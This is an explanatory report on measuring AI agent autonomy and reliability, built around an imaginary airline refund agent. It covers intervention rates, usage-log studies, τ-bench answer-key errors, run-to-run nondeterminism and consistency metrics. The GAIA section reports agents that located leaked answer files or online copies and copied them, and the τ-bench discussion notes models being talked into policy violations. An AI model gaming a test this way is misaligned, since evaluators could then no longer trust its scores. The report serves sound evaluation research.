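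Suppose the airline agent completes 80% of test tasks alone, 90% with a clerk's approvals and 97% when the clerk also gives advice. The agent is level 5 if the testers require 75%, level 4 if they require 85% and level 3 if they require 95%. Its design is the same in all three cases, so the level depends on the agent's capability and the testers' standard rather than on how much independence the developers gave it. The method works even less well for a weak agent that has no way to accept help. The airline may have built it to run at level 5, but it would fail the first round and could not take part in the others. Assisted evaluation is still worth doing because it measures how much help an agent needs to do its job well.

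Anthropic concludes from its study of actual use that the model, the user and the product together determine how much autonomy an agent exercises, so developers do not control it alone. A developer can provide an approval button, but a user can turn approvals off, and the model may stop to ask a question when nobody required it to. The airline has more control than the maker of a coding tool because its customers cannot change the refund limit. But it still cannot fully determine how often the agent will ask for help, or whether a busy clerk will read a request before approving it.

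### Measuring autonomy from code and interventions

*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025), which Feng and colleagues discuss, proposes reading an agent's code to measure how much autonomy its developers have given it. This method is cheap and can't cause accidents because inspectors don't have to run the agent.

An inspector has plenty to examine. *Mind the Gap* (2026), an article on regulating agents, lists the mechanisms that make up an agent's autonomy: its standing instructions, its permissions to use other software, the isolation of its working environment and the code that coordinates its steps. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* likewise has levels that rise as users supply less input and developers write less of the code. An inspector of the airline agent would look for the refund tool and whatever enforces the $100 limit. If the limit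 is in the tool's code, the inspector can confirm that larger payments wait for a clerk. If it appears only in the agent's written instructions, the inspector knows what the airline intended but not whether the model will always comply.

Feng and colleagues accept code inspection as a preliminary step, but object that it misses how the user and the agent interact. A reader of the code can see that the agent is able to ask the customer a question, but not whether it asks in every conversation or in one out of fifty, because that depends on the model's output at run time.

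Intervention rates measure part of what happens during a run. *Defining AI Agents* gives two versions, which count approvals, reversals and other corrective steps by a supervisor. The first is the share of runs in which a person intervened:

intervention rate = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_N) / N

Here N is the number of runs, and h is 1 for a run with an intervention and 0 otherwise. The second version divides the total number of interventions by the total number of steps the agent took, so long runs don't look worse simply because they offer more chances to intervene.

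Suppose the airline agent handles 1,000 conversations of ten steps each, and 150 of them include one refund above $100. If the clerk decides each of those refunds and does nothing else, the intervention rate is 15% of conversations, or 1.5% of steps. The airline then raises the limit to $300, and 50 refunds need approval. The rate falls to 5% of conversations, although the agent's decisions are no better than before.

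The rate therefore describes the division of work and is little evidence of the agent's quality. The airline would learn more about quality by counting routine approvals separately from corrections. If the clerk rejected 6 of the 150 refunds, the airline would know that the clerk thought 4% of the agent's large refunds were wrong. A low correction rate could mean either that the agent rarely makes mistakes or that the clerk has stopped looking for them. Feng and colleagues list this kind of rubber-stamping as an unsolved problem for level 4 agents.

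### What usage logs show

Companies that run agents can also study records of real work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* uses two sources. The first is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API, through which customers' software sends requests to Claude. This sample covers thousands of customers, but Anthropic could not join the calls into complete sessions. The second is Claude Code, where Anthropic could follow whole sessions, but only for one product, used mainly for programming. To protect privacy, the researchers had Claude classify the conversations instead of reading them themselves, and they checked the classifications against internal data where they could.

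Anthropic estimated how long Claude Code works uninterrupted by measuring each turn from the moment the agent started until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median turn length was about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months. The rise described earlier, from under 25 to over 45 minutes, was in the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds. The 99.9th percentile fell somewhat after mid-January 2026. Anthropic suggests this may be because many new users joined and people returned from holiday projects to ordinary work.

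The study also measured how supervision changed with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action before it runs and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

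This explanation is plausible, but the data do not establish that an ordinary user would come to trust the agent in the same way. The figures on automatic approval cover people who joined after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study five months later. Anyone with 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day, and such heavy users may have differed from the others from the start. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

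The agent also limited its own autonomy. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. The most common reason, at 35% of these stops, was to offer a choice between approaches. Anthropic cautions that the agent may not have stopped at the right moments. An intervention rate that counted only human interruptions would leave out these questions.

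In the API sample, about 73% of tool calls appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible. The 73% figure is probably too high, because manual checks found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Human involvement was lower on complex work, at 67% of calls compared with 87% on the simplest tasks. This is a concern if mistakes are also hardest to notice in complex tasks, although approving every action becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

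Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people currently give them. Its best evidence comes from its own staff's use of Claude Code. Between August and December 2025, the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. However, these are skilled users at the company that makes the model, and Anthropic used Claude to judge which sessions had succeeded. Anthropic also cites an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours. That estimate is based on how long the tasks take a person, not how long the agent runs, and it is for a 50% success rate. A user whose agent fails at half of such tasks has good reason to keep checking its work.

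Working time is an imperfect measure of autonomy. A faster model can do the same work in a shorter turn, and a model that gets stuck can produce a longer one. The API records also leave out much of the context in which an agent acts. A refund that looks fully automatic in Anthropic's logs might go to a clerk before the airline pays it, and an apparent financial trade might be part of a simulation. Because Anthropic sampled individual tool calls, agents that make many calls count for more than agents that finish a job in two or three. The logs also can't show whether a person who clicked "approve" read what they were approving.

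The airline would have an advantage over Anthropic here because it could connect each of its agent's tool calls to the clerk's decision and the eventual payment. It could also look for small refunds that staff later had to reverse, which would not be visible in the agent's working time or the clerk's approvals.

Later data show more directly who makes the decisions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, while Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Each user prompt led to about ten actions by Claude, rising to about 16 when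 Claude made most of the planning decisions and falling to about eight when the user made most of the execution decisions.

A measure of working time would not capture this split between planning and execution. An agent could run for an hour on a plan that the user had specified in detail, or decide in two minutes what the user's project should be. The split also makes it harder to assign a single level, because the typical user directs the planning, as an operator does in Feng and colleagues' scheme, but leaves most of the execution to the agent.

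The later study covers only interactive sessions, in which a person exchanges messages with Claude. Anthropic says that non-interactive use makes up a substantial share of activity and that the company still needs a framework for measuring it. The missing sessions are likely to include many that run with nobody present, which are the most relevant to the highest levels of every scale.

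## Setting the limits of the workflow and the test of success

Once the airline has decided what its agent may do without a clerk, it will want to know how often the agent succeeds, which depends on the requests it counts. Suppose the agent correctly handles 95% of simple date changes and 60% of group bookings. The same agent's overall success rate is 91.5% if one request in ten is a group booking, but 77.5% if half are. Neither figure means much unless the airline states which requests it covers.

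Engineers who build self-driving cars have a standard way of stating such limits, called the "operational design domain". This is the set of conditions a car's automated system is designed for, such as certain roads, speeds, weather and times of day. A low crash rate on dry city streets is evidence that the car is safe there, but doesn't show that it is safe on snowy motorways. If a level 4 car on the SAE scale can't continue within its domain, it must reach a safe stop without a driver's help. An airline agent needs a similar boundary, but detecting it is harder than sensing rain because the agent must work out from a customer's messages whether a request falls outside its job.

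### Writing the specification

The table lists what a specification should cover and fills in each item for the airline agent, using invented figures. Each entry should be specific enough that someone who did not build the agent can check it against the records.

| What to specify | The airline agent |
|---|---|
| Permitted inputs | Typed messages in English from a signed-in customer about that customer's own bookings, including from customers who argue or change their minds. Group bookings go to staff. |
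| Tools | Look up profiles and reservations, search flights, change a flight, cancel a trip, pay a refund, hand over to a clerk. |
| Permissions | Look up freely. Change, cancel or refund only after the customer's explicit yes. Pay up to $100 alone, and more only with a clerk's approval. |
| Rules | The current written policy, identified by date. |
| Time and cost | At most 30 turns and $0.50 in model fees per conversation. |
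| Stopping or asking a person | Stop when every request has an answer. Hand over if the rules don't cover the case, a tool fails twice or a limit is near. |
| Required end state | Bookings and payments match what the rules allow and the customer accepted, and the customer has the correct amounts. |
| Forbidden side effects | No change to any other booking, no disclosure of another customer's details, no double charge, no unauthorised compensation. |

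The required end state and the forbidden side effects need separate entries because an agent can cancel both the right trip and a wrong one. In many conversations the required end state is an unchanged database, such as when a customer requests a refund they are not entitled to.

A tighter specification may also improve the agent's work. *Benchmarking LLM Agents in Wealth-Management Workflows* (Milsom, 2025) compared two versions of each of 12 office tasks. One version left more for the agent to work out, while the other gave details such as file locations and formats. The agent generally completed more tasks with the detailed versions, with modest changes in cost. Finding files and delivering results in the right place limited the agent more than arithmetic did. The study is a master's dissertation that mainly tested one agent configuration on synthetic data, so its evidence is suggestive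 at best.

### How τ-bench tests the job

τ-bench, the source of the imaginary agent's design, turns much of such a specification into a test. Each task begins with a private instruction to the model that plays the customer. One such customer wants to fly to San Francisco instead of Los Angeles on the same day and, if a change is impossible, wants the agent to cancel and rebook. The agent doesn't see this instruction. It has the policy, the tools and a fixed date and time in May 2024, so that a rule about the last 24 hours has a definite answer.

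The task's author also records the actions that a correct agent would take. When the conversation ends, the software compares the agent's final database with the one those actions would produce. Some tasks also require the agent's messages to include a particular fact, such as a total price. A run either passes or fails. Yao and colleagues had agents repeat the tasks and introduced pass^k, the chance that all k runs of a task succeed.

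Testers still have to choose some of the limits themselves. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a study of which actions cause agents to fail, stopped each run after 30 turns and used Claude Sonnet 4 as the customer. *MAD-OPD* (2026), a paper on training models, allowed 300 steps on a later version of τ-bench and used Claude Opus 4.6 as the customer. Scores from such different settings are hard to compare, even if both carry the τ-bench name. The choice of customer model matters because that model makes mistakes too. In one task, the simulated customer confused the direction of a flight, and the agent could then fail by doing what the customer asked.

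### Grading the end state, the transcript or both

Checking the end state takes few resources, gives the same result every time and doesn't reward a polite but useless conversation. However, it doesn't cover the steps the agent took, so it can miss a skipped confirmation. If the right outcome is no change, an agent that crashes on the first turn may also pass.

An end-state check can also mark correct work as a failure. In one τ-bench task, the customer wanted the second-cheapest flight and two pairs of flights qualified, but the answer key listed only one.

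The choice of grader can also affect research findings. Cuadron and colleagues compared the number of actions in each run with the number in a successful run. On the airline tasks, each extra or missing action that changed the database cut the odds of success by 87% to 96%, depending on the model, while each extra or missing lookup cut them by at most 19%. Wrong changes surely do more harm than wasted lookups, but part of this difference comes from the grader, because it checks the database and lookups don't change the database.

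Reading the transcript can reveal problems that the end state doesn't show. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, examined 13 airline tasks in which the customer pressed the agent to break the rules. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo were about equally likely to pass a task five times out of five, but customers talked GPT-4 Turbo into a violation about four times as often. Although both models are old, the gap is a good reason to include persistent customers in the specification, because real customers will ask for exceptions more often than the test's customers do.

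Transcript grading can cause different errors. A checker that requires one exact sequence of tool calls will fail an agent that made the same calls in another valid order. An incomplete transcript can also mislead, since a reader who can't see the agent's instructions can't tell whether a shortcut violated them. Reading transcripts is also slow, so evaluators often have another language model do it.

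Kirgis and colleagues tested such judges by asking two models to find airline tasks where a fault in the test had caused a failure. They compared the results with their own review, which found 25 faulty tasks. GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks, 23 of them correctly, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33, 24 of them correctly. Both models missed few faulty tasks but raised many false alarms. These results may overstate the models' accuracy, because the human reviewers checked the tasks after seeing a first set of automated results.

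These errors suggest that the airline should split the checking between ordinary code and a model. Code can check the final database and confirm that a clerk approved each refund above $100. A model can judge what code can't, such as whether the customer's "fine, I suppose" meant yes, provided that people regularly check a sample of its verdicts. The code should be strict about the required format but accept harmless differences in how an agent writes a number, as Milsom recommends for graders.

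### Errors in the airline test

All these methods require a correct answer key, but the keys for τ-bench's airline tasks were often wrong. Cuadron and colleagues reviewed every task by hand and found errors in 24 of the 50. In one, a customer complained about a delay but did not want to change or cancel the flight. The policy allowed compensation only after a change or cancellation, but the answer key included a $150 certificate, so an agent could pass only by breaking the policy. In another task, the key included a charge for two bags that should have been free.

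The researchers also judged 31 of the 50 customer instructions too vague. For example, a customer might offer to pay with "the credit card" while having two on file. Real customers say such things, and a good agent asks which card, but the simulated customer had no basis for an answer and the answer key accepted only one card.

τ-bench Verified corrects the answer keys in τ-bench, allows several outcomes where more than one is valid, and adds detail to the instructions. The table gives average success on the airline tasks over three runs.

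| Model | Original tasks | Verified tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% |

GPT-5 moved from last place to first, so an airline that had used the original scores to choose among these models would have ranked the best one lowest. On the benchmark's retail tasks, where the researchers put the effective ceiling at 92% rather than 70%, scores rose by only 3 to 9 points.

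Some of the repairs are debatable. In one corrected task, a customer says that somebody approved a cancellation by phone, and the new answer key requires the agent to look up the booking and cancel it. Looking up the booking is a weak way to verify that approval, and an airline might well prefer its agent to refuse.

Kirgis and colleagues audited the same tasks separately. They looked for tasks that almost no agent passed and tasks on which stronger agents did worse than weaker ones, since both patterns suggest that a task is faulty. They found 25 faulty tasks, including 20 of the 24 that Cuadron and colleagues had found. The two teams disagreed about nine of the 50 tasks in the test, or nearly a fifth.

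When Kirgis and colleagues removed the faulty tasks, which made up half the test, the average chance of passing a task five times out of five rose from 20.8% to 40.0% across 13 models. The score would have doubled if no agent had ever passed a faulty task consistently. The actual rise was close to that, so agents almost never did.

Rabanser and colleagues also dropped faulty tasks instead of repairing them, keeping the 26 in which Cuadron and colleagues had found no fault. The same Princeton University team runs Princeton HAL, whose *Benchmark* page for this subset lists a best success rate of 83.1%, compared with 58.8% on its page for all 50 tasks. Dropping tasks avoids arguments about how to repair them, but leaves a test so small that one task changes the success rate by nearly four percentage points.

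The faults had distorted the measure of the agents' calibration as well as their success rate. An agent that solves a task and says it is confident looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. On the clean subset, the same agents' stated confidence matched their results much better.

### Answers within an agent's reach

A test can also make agents look better than they are. GAIA, by Mialon and colleagues, tests how well general assistants browse the web, handle files and reason over several steps. Rabanser and colleagues used 165 of its tasks, at three levels of difficulty. A grader compares the agent's final answer with a stored one, so an agent that finds the stored answer can pass without solving the task.

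The Princeton team checked its own scaffold and found three ways for this to happen, which Princeton HAL's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* describes:

- Each task came with an input file that also held the correct answer. The scaffold gave the agent only the part it needed, but the agent could open the folder containing the whole file. The team removed the answers from the files.
- The full paths of attached files contained GAIA's name, which revealed that the task came from a well-known benchmark. The team removed the name.
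- Copies of the answers were available online, and in many runs the agent went straight to one. The team blocked the common sites that host them.

Blocking is probably the least secure of these fixes, because many GAIA tasks require the web and anybody can post a new copy. Reading transcripts is a useful second defence because an agent may reveal what it is doing. In earlier tests that Kirgis and colleagues describe, agents noted that they had found "a benchmark for testing AI systems" and then copied its answers.

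The same check exposed faults that had lowered scores. For example, the agent had failed every task involving one type of spreadsheet file because a piece of software was missing. The team fixed these faults in the same revision, so comparing GAIA scores before and after it would not isolate the effect of the leaks.

τ-bench has had a leak of its own. One agent learned from a file of worked examples that included tasks from the test, and Princeton HAL's *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard removed its results.

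### Newer versions and current scores

Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, lists two extensions of the benchmark, released in June 2025 and March 2026. *τ²-bench* adds a telecom job in which the customer also has tools. The agent can see the company's records but not the state of the customer's phone, so it has to talk the customer through some of the steps. The airline agent would need this kind of test if customers had to do part of the work, such as uploading a passport on the airline's website.

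τ³-bench adds voice calls and a banking job, and incorporates corrections to the older tasks from Amazon, Anthropic and others. On ordinary text tasks, Sierra reports about 85% success for models that reason at length before replying and 54% for models that don't. Voice agents managed 26% to 38% with realistic noise and interruptions, often because they misheard a name or email address and could not identify the customer. An airline therefore can't use a text score to predict how the same service would work by phone.

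*τ-Emotion-Bench* (October 2026) gives the simulated customers emotions. It covers ten kinds of business, and its tasks need an average of 6.5 tool calls, compared with 3.0 in the original.

The best models now routinely exceed 80% on the airline, retail and telecom tasks, according to Sierra's *𝜏-knowledge*. The banking tasks are much harder because the agent has to find the relevant rules among 698 documents. GPT-5.2 completed 25.5% of them when the test came out, and GPT-5.5 later reached 37.4%. Newer models may do better. Finding the documents was only part of the difficulty, since success in the launch tests rose only to about 40% when Sierra gave the agent the right ones. An airline with a large rulebook should expect its agent to score closer to the banking results than the airline ones.

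## Measuring consistency over repeated runs

Even with a correct answer key, a single run can be a misleading measure of an agent's performance. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, ran the models Qwen and Gemini several times on an expense-reimbursement task. Qwen scored 0.80 on its first run and 0.10 on its third, while Gemini scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70. A company that tried each model once could have preferred either, depending on which runs it saw.

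### Why identical requests give different runs

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software that runs it usually picks one at random, favouring the more likely ones. A setting called temperature controls how random this choice is. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most probable token, so the same request should produce the same text every time.

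Language models often give different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature 0. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) reports that Qwen3-235B produced 80 different answers when given the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

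Part of the cause is rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order of addition can change the total. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 disappears in rounding. If it does the subtraction first, it gets 0.1. The differences inside a language model are normally far smaller, but they can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally probable.

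Rounding makes runs differ only when the computer adds the numbers in a different order. Thinking Machines Lab traced the changing order to batching. A server handles several users' requests together, and the number of requests in the batch affects how the software splits up its sums. An airline agent's next step can therefore depend on how busy the model provider's server is. The lab rejected a common explanation, that a processor's parallel parts finish their work unpredictably, because the operations that generate text rarely depend on which part finishes first. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and version of the processors matter too, especially for models that reason at length, because an early rounding difference can lead to a different chain of thought.

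Engineers can remove this source of variation. When Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant operations so that batch size no longer affected the order of the sums, all 1,000 answers were identical. The rewritten operations were slower. In a test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26, even after some tuning. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes building the same approach into SGLang, a program for running language models. An airline that rents a model over the internet would have to rely on its provider to make this change.

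Agents' results also vary between runs because their environment changes. A search for Saturday flights returns different results once seats sell out, and a tool that worked a minute ago may time out. In τ-bench, the simulated customer may word the same request differently on each run. The model can also change without notice. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, had agents repeat one programming task hundreds of times on rented models. They could fix each model's name, but not the version or the routing behind it.

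Small differences can grow over a run, because each turn adds to the record the model uses in the next. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs of one agent at temperature 0 that matched for the first 93 tokens. The agent then proposed to "search for" a piece of code in one run and to "check" the source in the other. In the first run, it looked in a single file and made its change in the wrong place, while in the second it searched a whole folder and fixed the fault. Two runs can't prove that the wording caused the failure, but they show how early two runs can diverge.

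The same researchers measured the effect on SWE-bench Verified, 500 programming tasks from real software projects. They tested three models in two scaffolds at two temperatures and ran each combination ten times on every task, for 60,000 runs in all. Within each combination, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Temperature 0 did not reduce the spread, and for one agent it cut the average success rate from 31.4% to 20.4%.

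*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against treating that range as a universal constant, so an airline would have to measure its own. It should expect a wider range from a small test, because random variation shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks. Results from a 50-task test would vary about three times as much as those from a 500-task test with a similar mix of difficulty.

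An agent that always gives the same reply to the same text is not necessarily dependable. It may fail when a customer adds a comma, and repeating the original text would never reveal that failure.

### The chance of one success and the chance of no failures

Testers summarise repeated runs with two similarly named measures. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. With k = 1, both equal the average success rate.

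Suppose testers run a task n times and the agent succeeds c times. Yao and colleagues give these estimators, which testers then average over all the tasks:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n, and it is zero if k is larger than n. The first formula is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. If an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 runs, there are 252 ways to choose five of the 10 runs, and 56 of those groups contain no failure. The estimate of pass^5 is 56/252, or about 0.22. The estimate of pass@5 is 1, because only two runs failed and every group of five therefore contains a success.

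For a task with a true success rate of 80%, pass^5 is 0.33, and the estimator above averages 0.33 over many sets of ten runs. Raising each set's observed success rate to the fifth power also gives 0.33 when exactly eight runs succeed, but the number of successes varies between sets, and the results average about 0.41.

The two agents described earlier each handle 80% of requests. The steady one always fails the same two tasks in ten, while the erratic one solves each task 80% of the time. The table gives their true values, including outcome consistency, which is explained below.

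| Measure | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| pass^5 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| pass@5 | 0.80 | 0.9997 |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |

The erratic agent looks far better on pass@5 and far worse on pass^5. The right measure depends on whether someone can pick out the successful run. A programmer can ask for five versions of a program, test them and keep one that works. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found that keeping the best of three attempts, after rejecting any that broke the task's rules, reliably gave a better program than a single attempt. An airline can't pay a refund five times and keep only the correct payment, so pass^k is more relevant for its agent.

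pass^k is easy to misread, though. It concerns repeated attempts at the same task, so a pass^5 of 0.80 does not mean that five customers in a row have an 80% chance of good service. If five customers bring requests at random from a large pool with the same mix, the chance that all five succeed is 0.33 with either agent. Both agents fail one customer in five. The steady agent's only advantage is that its failures are predictable.

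Real agents fall between these extremes. One agent tested by Bjarnason and colleagues solved 34.4% of the programming tasks on average, with a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. If it had been equally likely to solve every task, its pass@5 would have been about 88% and its pass^5 about 0.5%. It evidently solved some tasks reliably, others almost never, and many only some of the time. A stronger agent, which solved 63.5% on average, had a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%.

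All these calculations assume that the runs are independent. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) notes that runs sharing a database aren't independent if earlier runs change the data. If the airline's agent cancels the Denver trip in its first run, it can't cancel that trip again in the second, so testers need to restore the database before each run.

### Outcome consistency and a corrected formula

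pass^k falls when an agent is erratic, but also when it is simply weak. Rabanser and colleagues wanted a measure of consistency alone. Their outcome consistency for one task is

(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs that succeeded. The score is 1 if every run succeeds or every run fails, and 0 if the runs split evenly. Testers average it over the tasks. For the erratic agent, with a p of 0.8 on every task, it is 0.6², or 0.36. Rabanser and colleagues also imagine an airline agent that approves the same refund on three attempts out of five and denies it on the other two, which would score only 0.04.

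An agent that fails every task on every run therefore gets a perfect score of 1. This follows from measuring consistency separately from capability, but it means that the score, quoted alone, could lead an airline to choose an agent that usually fails. On Princeton HAL's tracker, an agent with 16.7% average success has an outcome consistency of 0.80, while one with 71.1% success has 0.71.

The research team's preprint used a different formula, and it was wrong. It compared how much a task's results varied with the most they could have varied:

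1 − s² / (p(1 − p))

Here s² is the sample variance, a standard measure of spread. To calculate it, the researchers counted a success as 1 and a failure as 0, added up the squared distances from the average, and divided by one less than the number of runs. (They also added a tiny constant to the denominator so that the formula would still work when p was 0 or 1.)

Suppose an agent succeeds in four of five runs, for an average of 0.8. The squared distances from that average add up to 0.8, and dividing by four gives a sample variance of 0.2. p(1 − p) is 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16. The ratio of the sample variance to p(1 − p) is therefore 1.25, and the score is 1 − 1.25, or −0.25. The software replaced negative scores with zero.

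Every task with mixed results scored zero. When each run is recorded as a success or a failure, the sample variance equals p(1 − p) multiplied by K/(K − 1), where p is the observed success rate and K is the number of runs. The ratio of the sample variance to p(1 − p) was therefore always above 1. An agent that succeeded in 99 of 100 runs got the same zero as one that succeeded in 50, and the average over tasks was the share of tasks on which all runs agreed.

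Four readers, Ben Crestel, Davi Valério, Jonathan Almeida and Adriana Prado, independently alerted the researchers to the problem. Princeton HAL attributes it to the extra factor of K/(K − 1), which comes from dividing by K − 1 instead of K. That factor explains the negative scores, but without it the ratio would be exactly 1, and the score zero, for every task with both successes and failures. The denominator therefore also had to change, from the variance at the agent's own success rate, p, to the largest possible variance, 0.25. The score then becomes 1 − 4p(1 − p), or (2p − 1)².

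The corrected formula describes the runs testers observed, and a small number of runs tends to make an agent look more consistent than it is. With five runs per task, the erratic agent would average about 0.49 instead of 0.36, and an agent that succeeded half the time on every task would average about 0.20 instead of 0. Scores based on different numbers of runs are therefore not directly comparable.

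An agent can also be consistently wrong. Mehta ran four models ten times each on 200 questions that required looking up documents. On 5.5% to 10% of the questions, depending on the model, the agent took almost the same steps every time and its most common answer was wrong. Taking a majority vote of three runs improved accuracy by two points at most. Answering only when all three runs agreed worked better for three of the four models, raising their accuracy to between 87% and 88%, but they then answered only 54% to 62% of the questions. The airline could similarly try a request in three copies of its database and call a clerk if the results differed, but this wouldn't catch an error that all three runs shared.

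### Consistency of actions and cost

Two runs can reach the same result by different routes. Rabanser and colleagues compare the routes by how often the agent used each type of action and by the order of the actions. For the order, they find the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that would turn one list of actions into the other, divide it by the length of the longer list, and subtract the result from 1. Princeton University's *Methodology* adds that these comparisons include only successful runs, since a failed run may differ for unrelated reasons.

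Suppose the airline agent fetches the customer's profile, fetches the reservation, searches for flights and makes the change. In another run, it searches before fetching the reservation. Two substitutions turn one list of actions into the other, so the order score is 1 − 2/4, or 0.5. The score for the mix of actions is 1 because both runs contain the same actions.

This difference is harmless because both swapped steps only look things up. The order matters more for actions that change something. If the agent cancels the old flight before checking that the new one has a seat, a fault between the two steps could leave the customer with no flight. If nothing fails, both orders would produce the same database, so an end-state check would miss the risk.

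*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested which differences between repeated runs are associated with failure. Six models attempted 19 office tasks ten times each, using simulated tools that always returned the same result for the same input. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement between runs averaged 0.87 for the sequence of tools and 0.69 for the inputs to those tools. The agents' final messages were almost never identical. Where the tool sequences were more consistent than the median, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% in the rest. Consistency of inputs had no clear relationship with success.

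However, forcing an agent to follow one sequence might not make it more successful, because a hard task could cause both inconsistency and failure. When Mehta adjusted for difficulty in the document-search study, the link between consistency and accuracy weakened, and for the most consistent model it disappeared. Yagubyan's results also don't show that varied inputs are safe in general. Although searching for "Alice" instead of "alice" changes nothing, sending a refund to a different card changes the outcome.

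For complex tasks, Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* advises developers to check the outcome rather than require a fixed sequence of steps, because an unexpected route may be correct. Rabanser and colleagues likewise let users leave the route scores out of the total, and note that varied output is desirable in a brainstorming tool. The airline could fix the order of the few risky steps, such as confirmation before payment, and let the agent do its lookups in any order.

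Resource use can also vary, even when the outcome doesn't. Rabanser and colleagues divide the standard deviation of each resource, such as money, time or tool calls, by its average. They take the mean of these ratios, v, and score the agent at e⁻ᵛ. If four conversations cost $0.05 each in model fees and a fifth costs $0.30, the average and the standard deviation are both $0.10, so the ratio is 1. If money is the only resource counted, the score is e⁻¹, or about 0.37.

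The published descriptions of the cost measure differ on which runs to include. The paper's appendix limits it to successful runs, while Princeton University says on its methods page that it does not depend on the outcome. The choice matters because a run costs little if the agent gives up early and a lot if it gets stuck. An airline pays for both kinds of run, so it needs the figure for all runs to set a budget. It also needs the figure for successful runs to tell whether ordinary work has a predictable price.

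### How many runs a claim needs

Suppose the airline wants to claim that its agent mishandles fewer than 1% of requests. It runs some tests and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, known as the 95% upper confidence bound:

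(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. The table gives the exact bounds.

| Runs with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Five successes out of five are thus compatible with an agent that fails almost half the time, and five is a common number of repeats in agent tests. Showing a failure rate below 1% takes about 300 runs without a failure. If the airline plans to tolerate one failure, it needs about 475 runs to support the same claim. It should choose the number of runs in advance, because testers who stop as soon as the figures look good tend to overstate the agent's reliability.

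When testers compare two agents, both scores are uncertain. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many times testers must run the whole 500-task programming test on each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With typical variation, detecting a two-point difference takes about nine runs per agent, and detecting a one-point difference takes 36, or 18,000 task attempts per agent. A ten-point difference may be detectable in a single run.

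The numbers can be even less favourable on a single task. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka asked agents to improve a program that predicts which US flights will leave late, and scored the program on how well it ranked late flights above punctual ones. They ran six combinations of agent and model 52 times each. Scores typically varied more between identical runs than between the averages of the six combinations. With three runs of each, the weaker of two combinations came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. The researchers estimated that telling the agents apart would take 39 to 113 runs of each. An airline choosing between two similar agents may do better to pick the cheaper one than to pay for that many tests.

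### Why repeats of one task are not enough

The 300 runs support a claim only about the requests they represent. If the airline tests one simple refund 300 times without a failure, it has good evidence that the agent can handle that refund, but almost no evidence that it can help a customer with two bookings and a voucher.

Suppose the airline tests the steady agent on three requests picked at random from a large pool, running each 100 times. The agent always succeeds on 80% of the requests in the pool, so the chance that it always succeeds on all three is 0.8³, or 51%. About half the time, the airline would see 300 clean runs and conclude that the failure rate was below 1%, when it was 20%. The formula is correct for independent samples of the agent's work, but 300 runs of only three requests are not independent.

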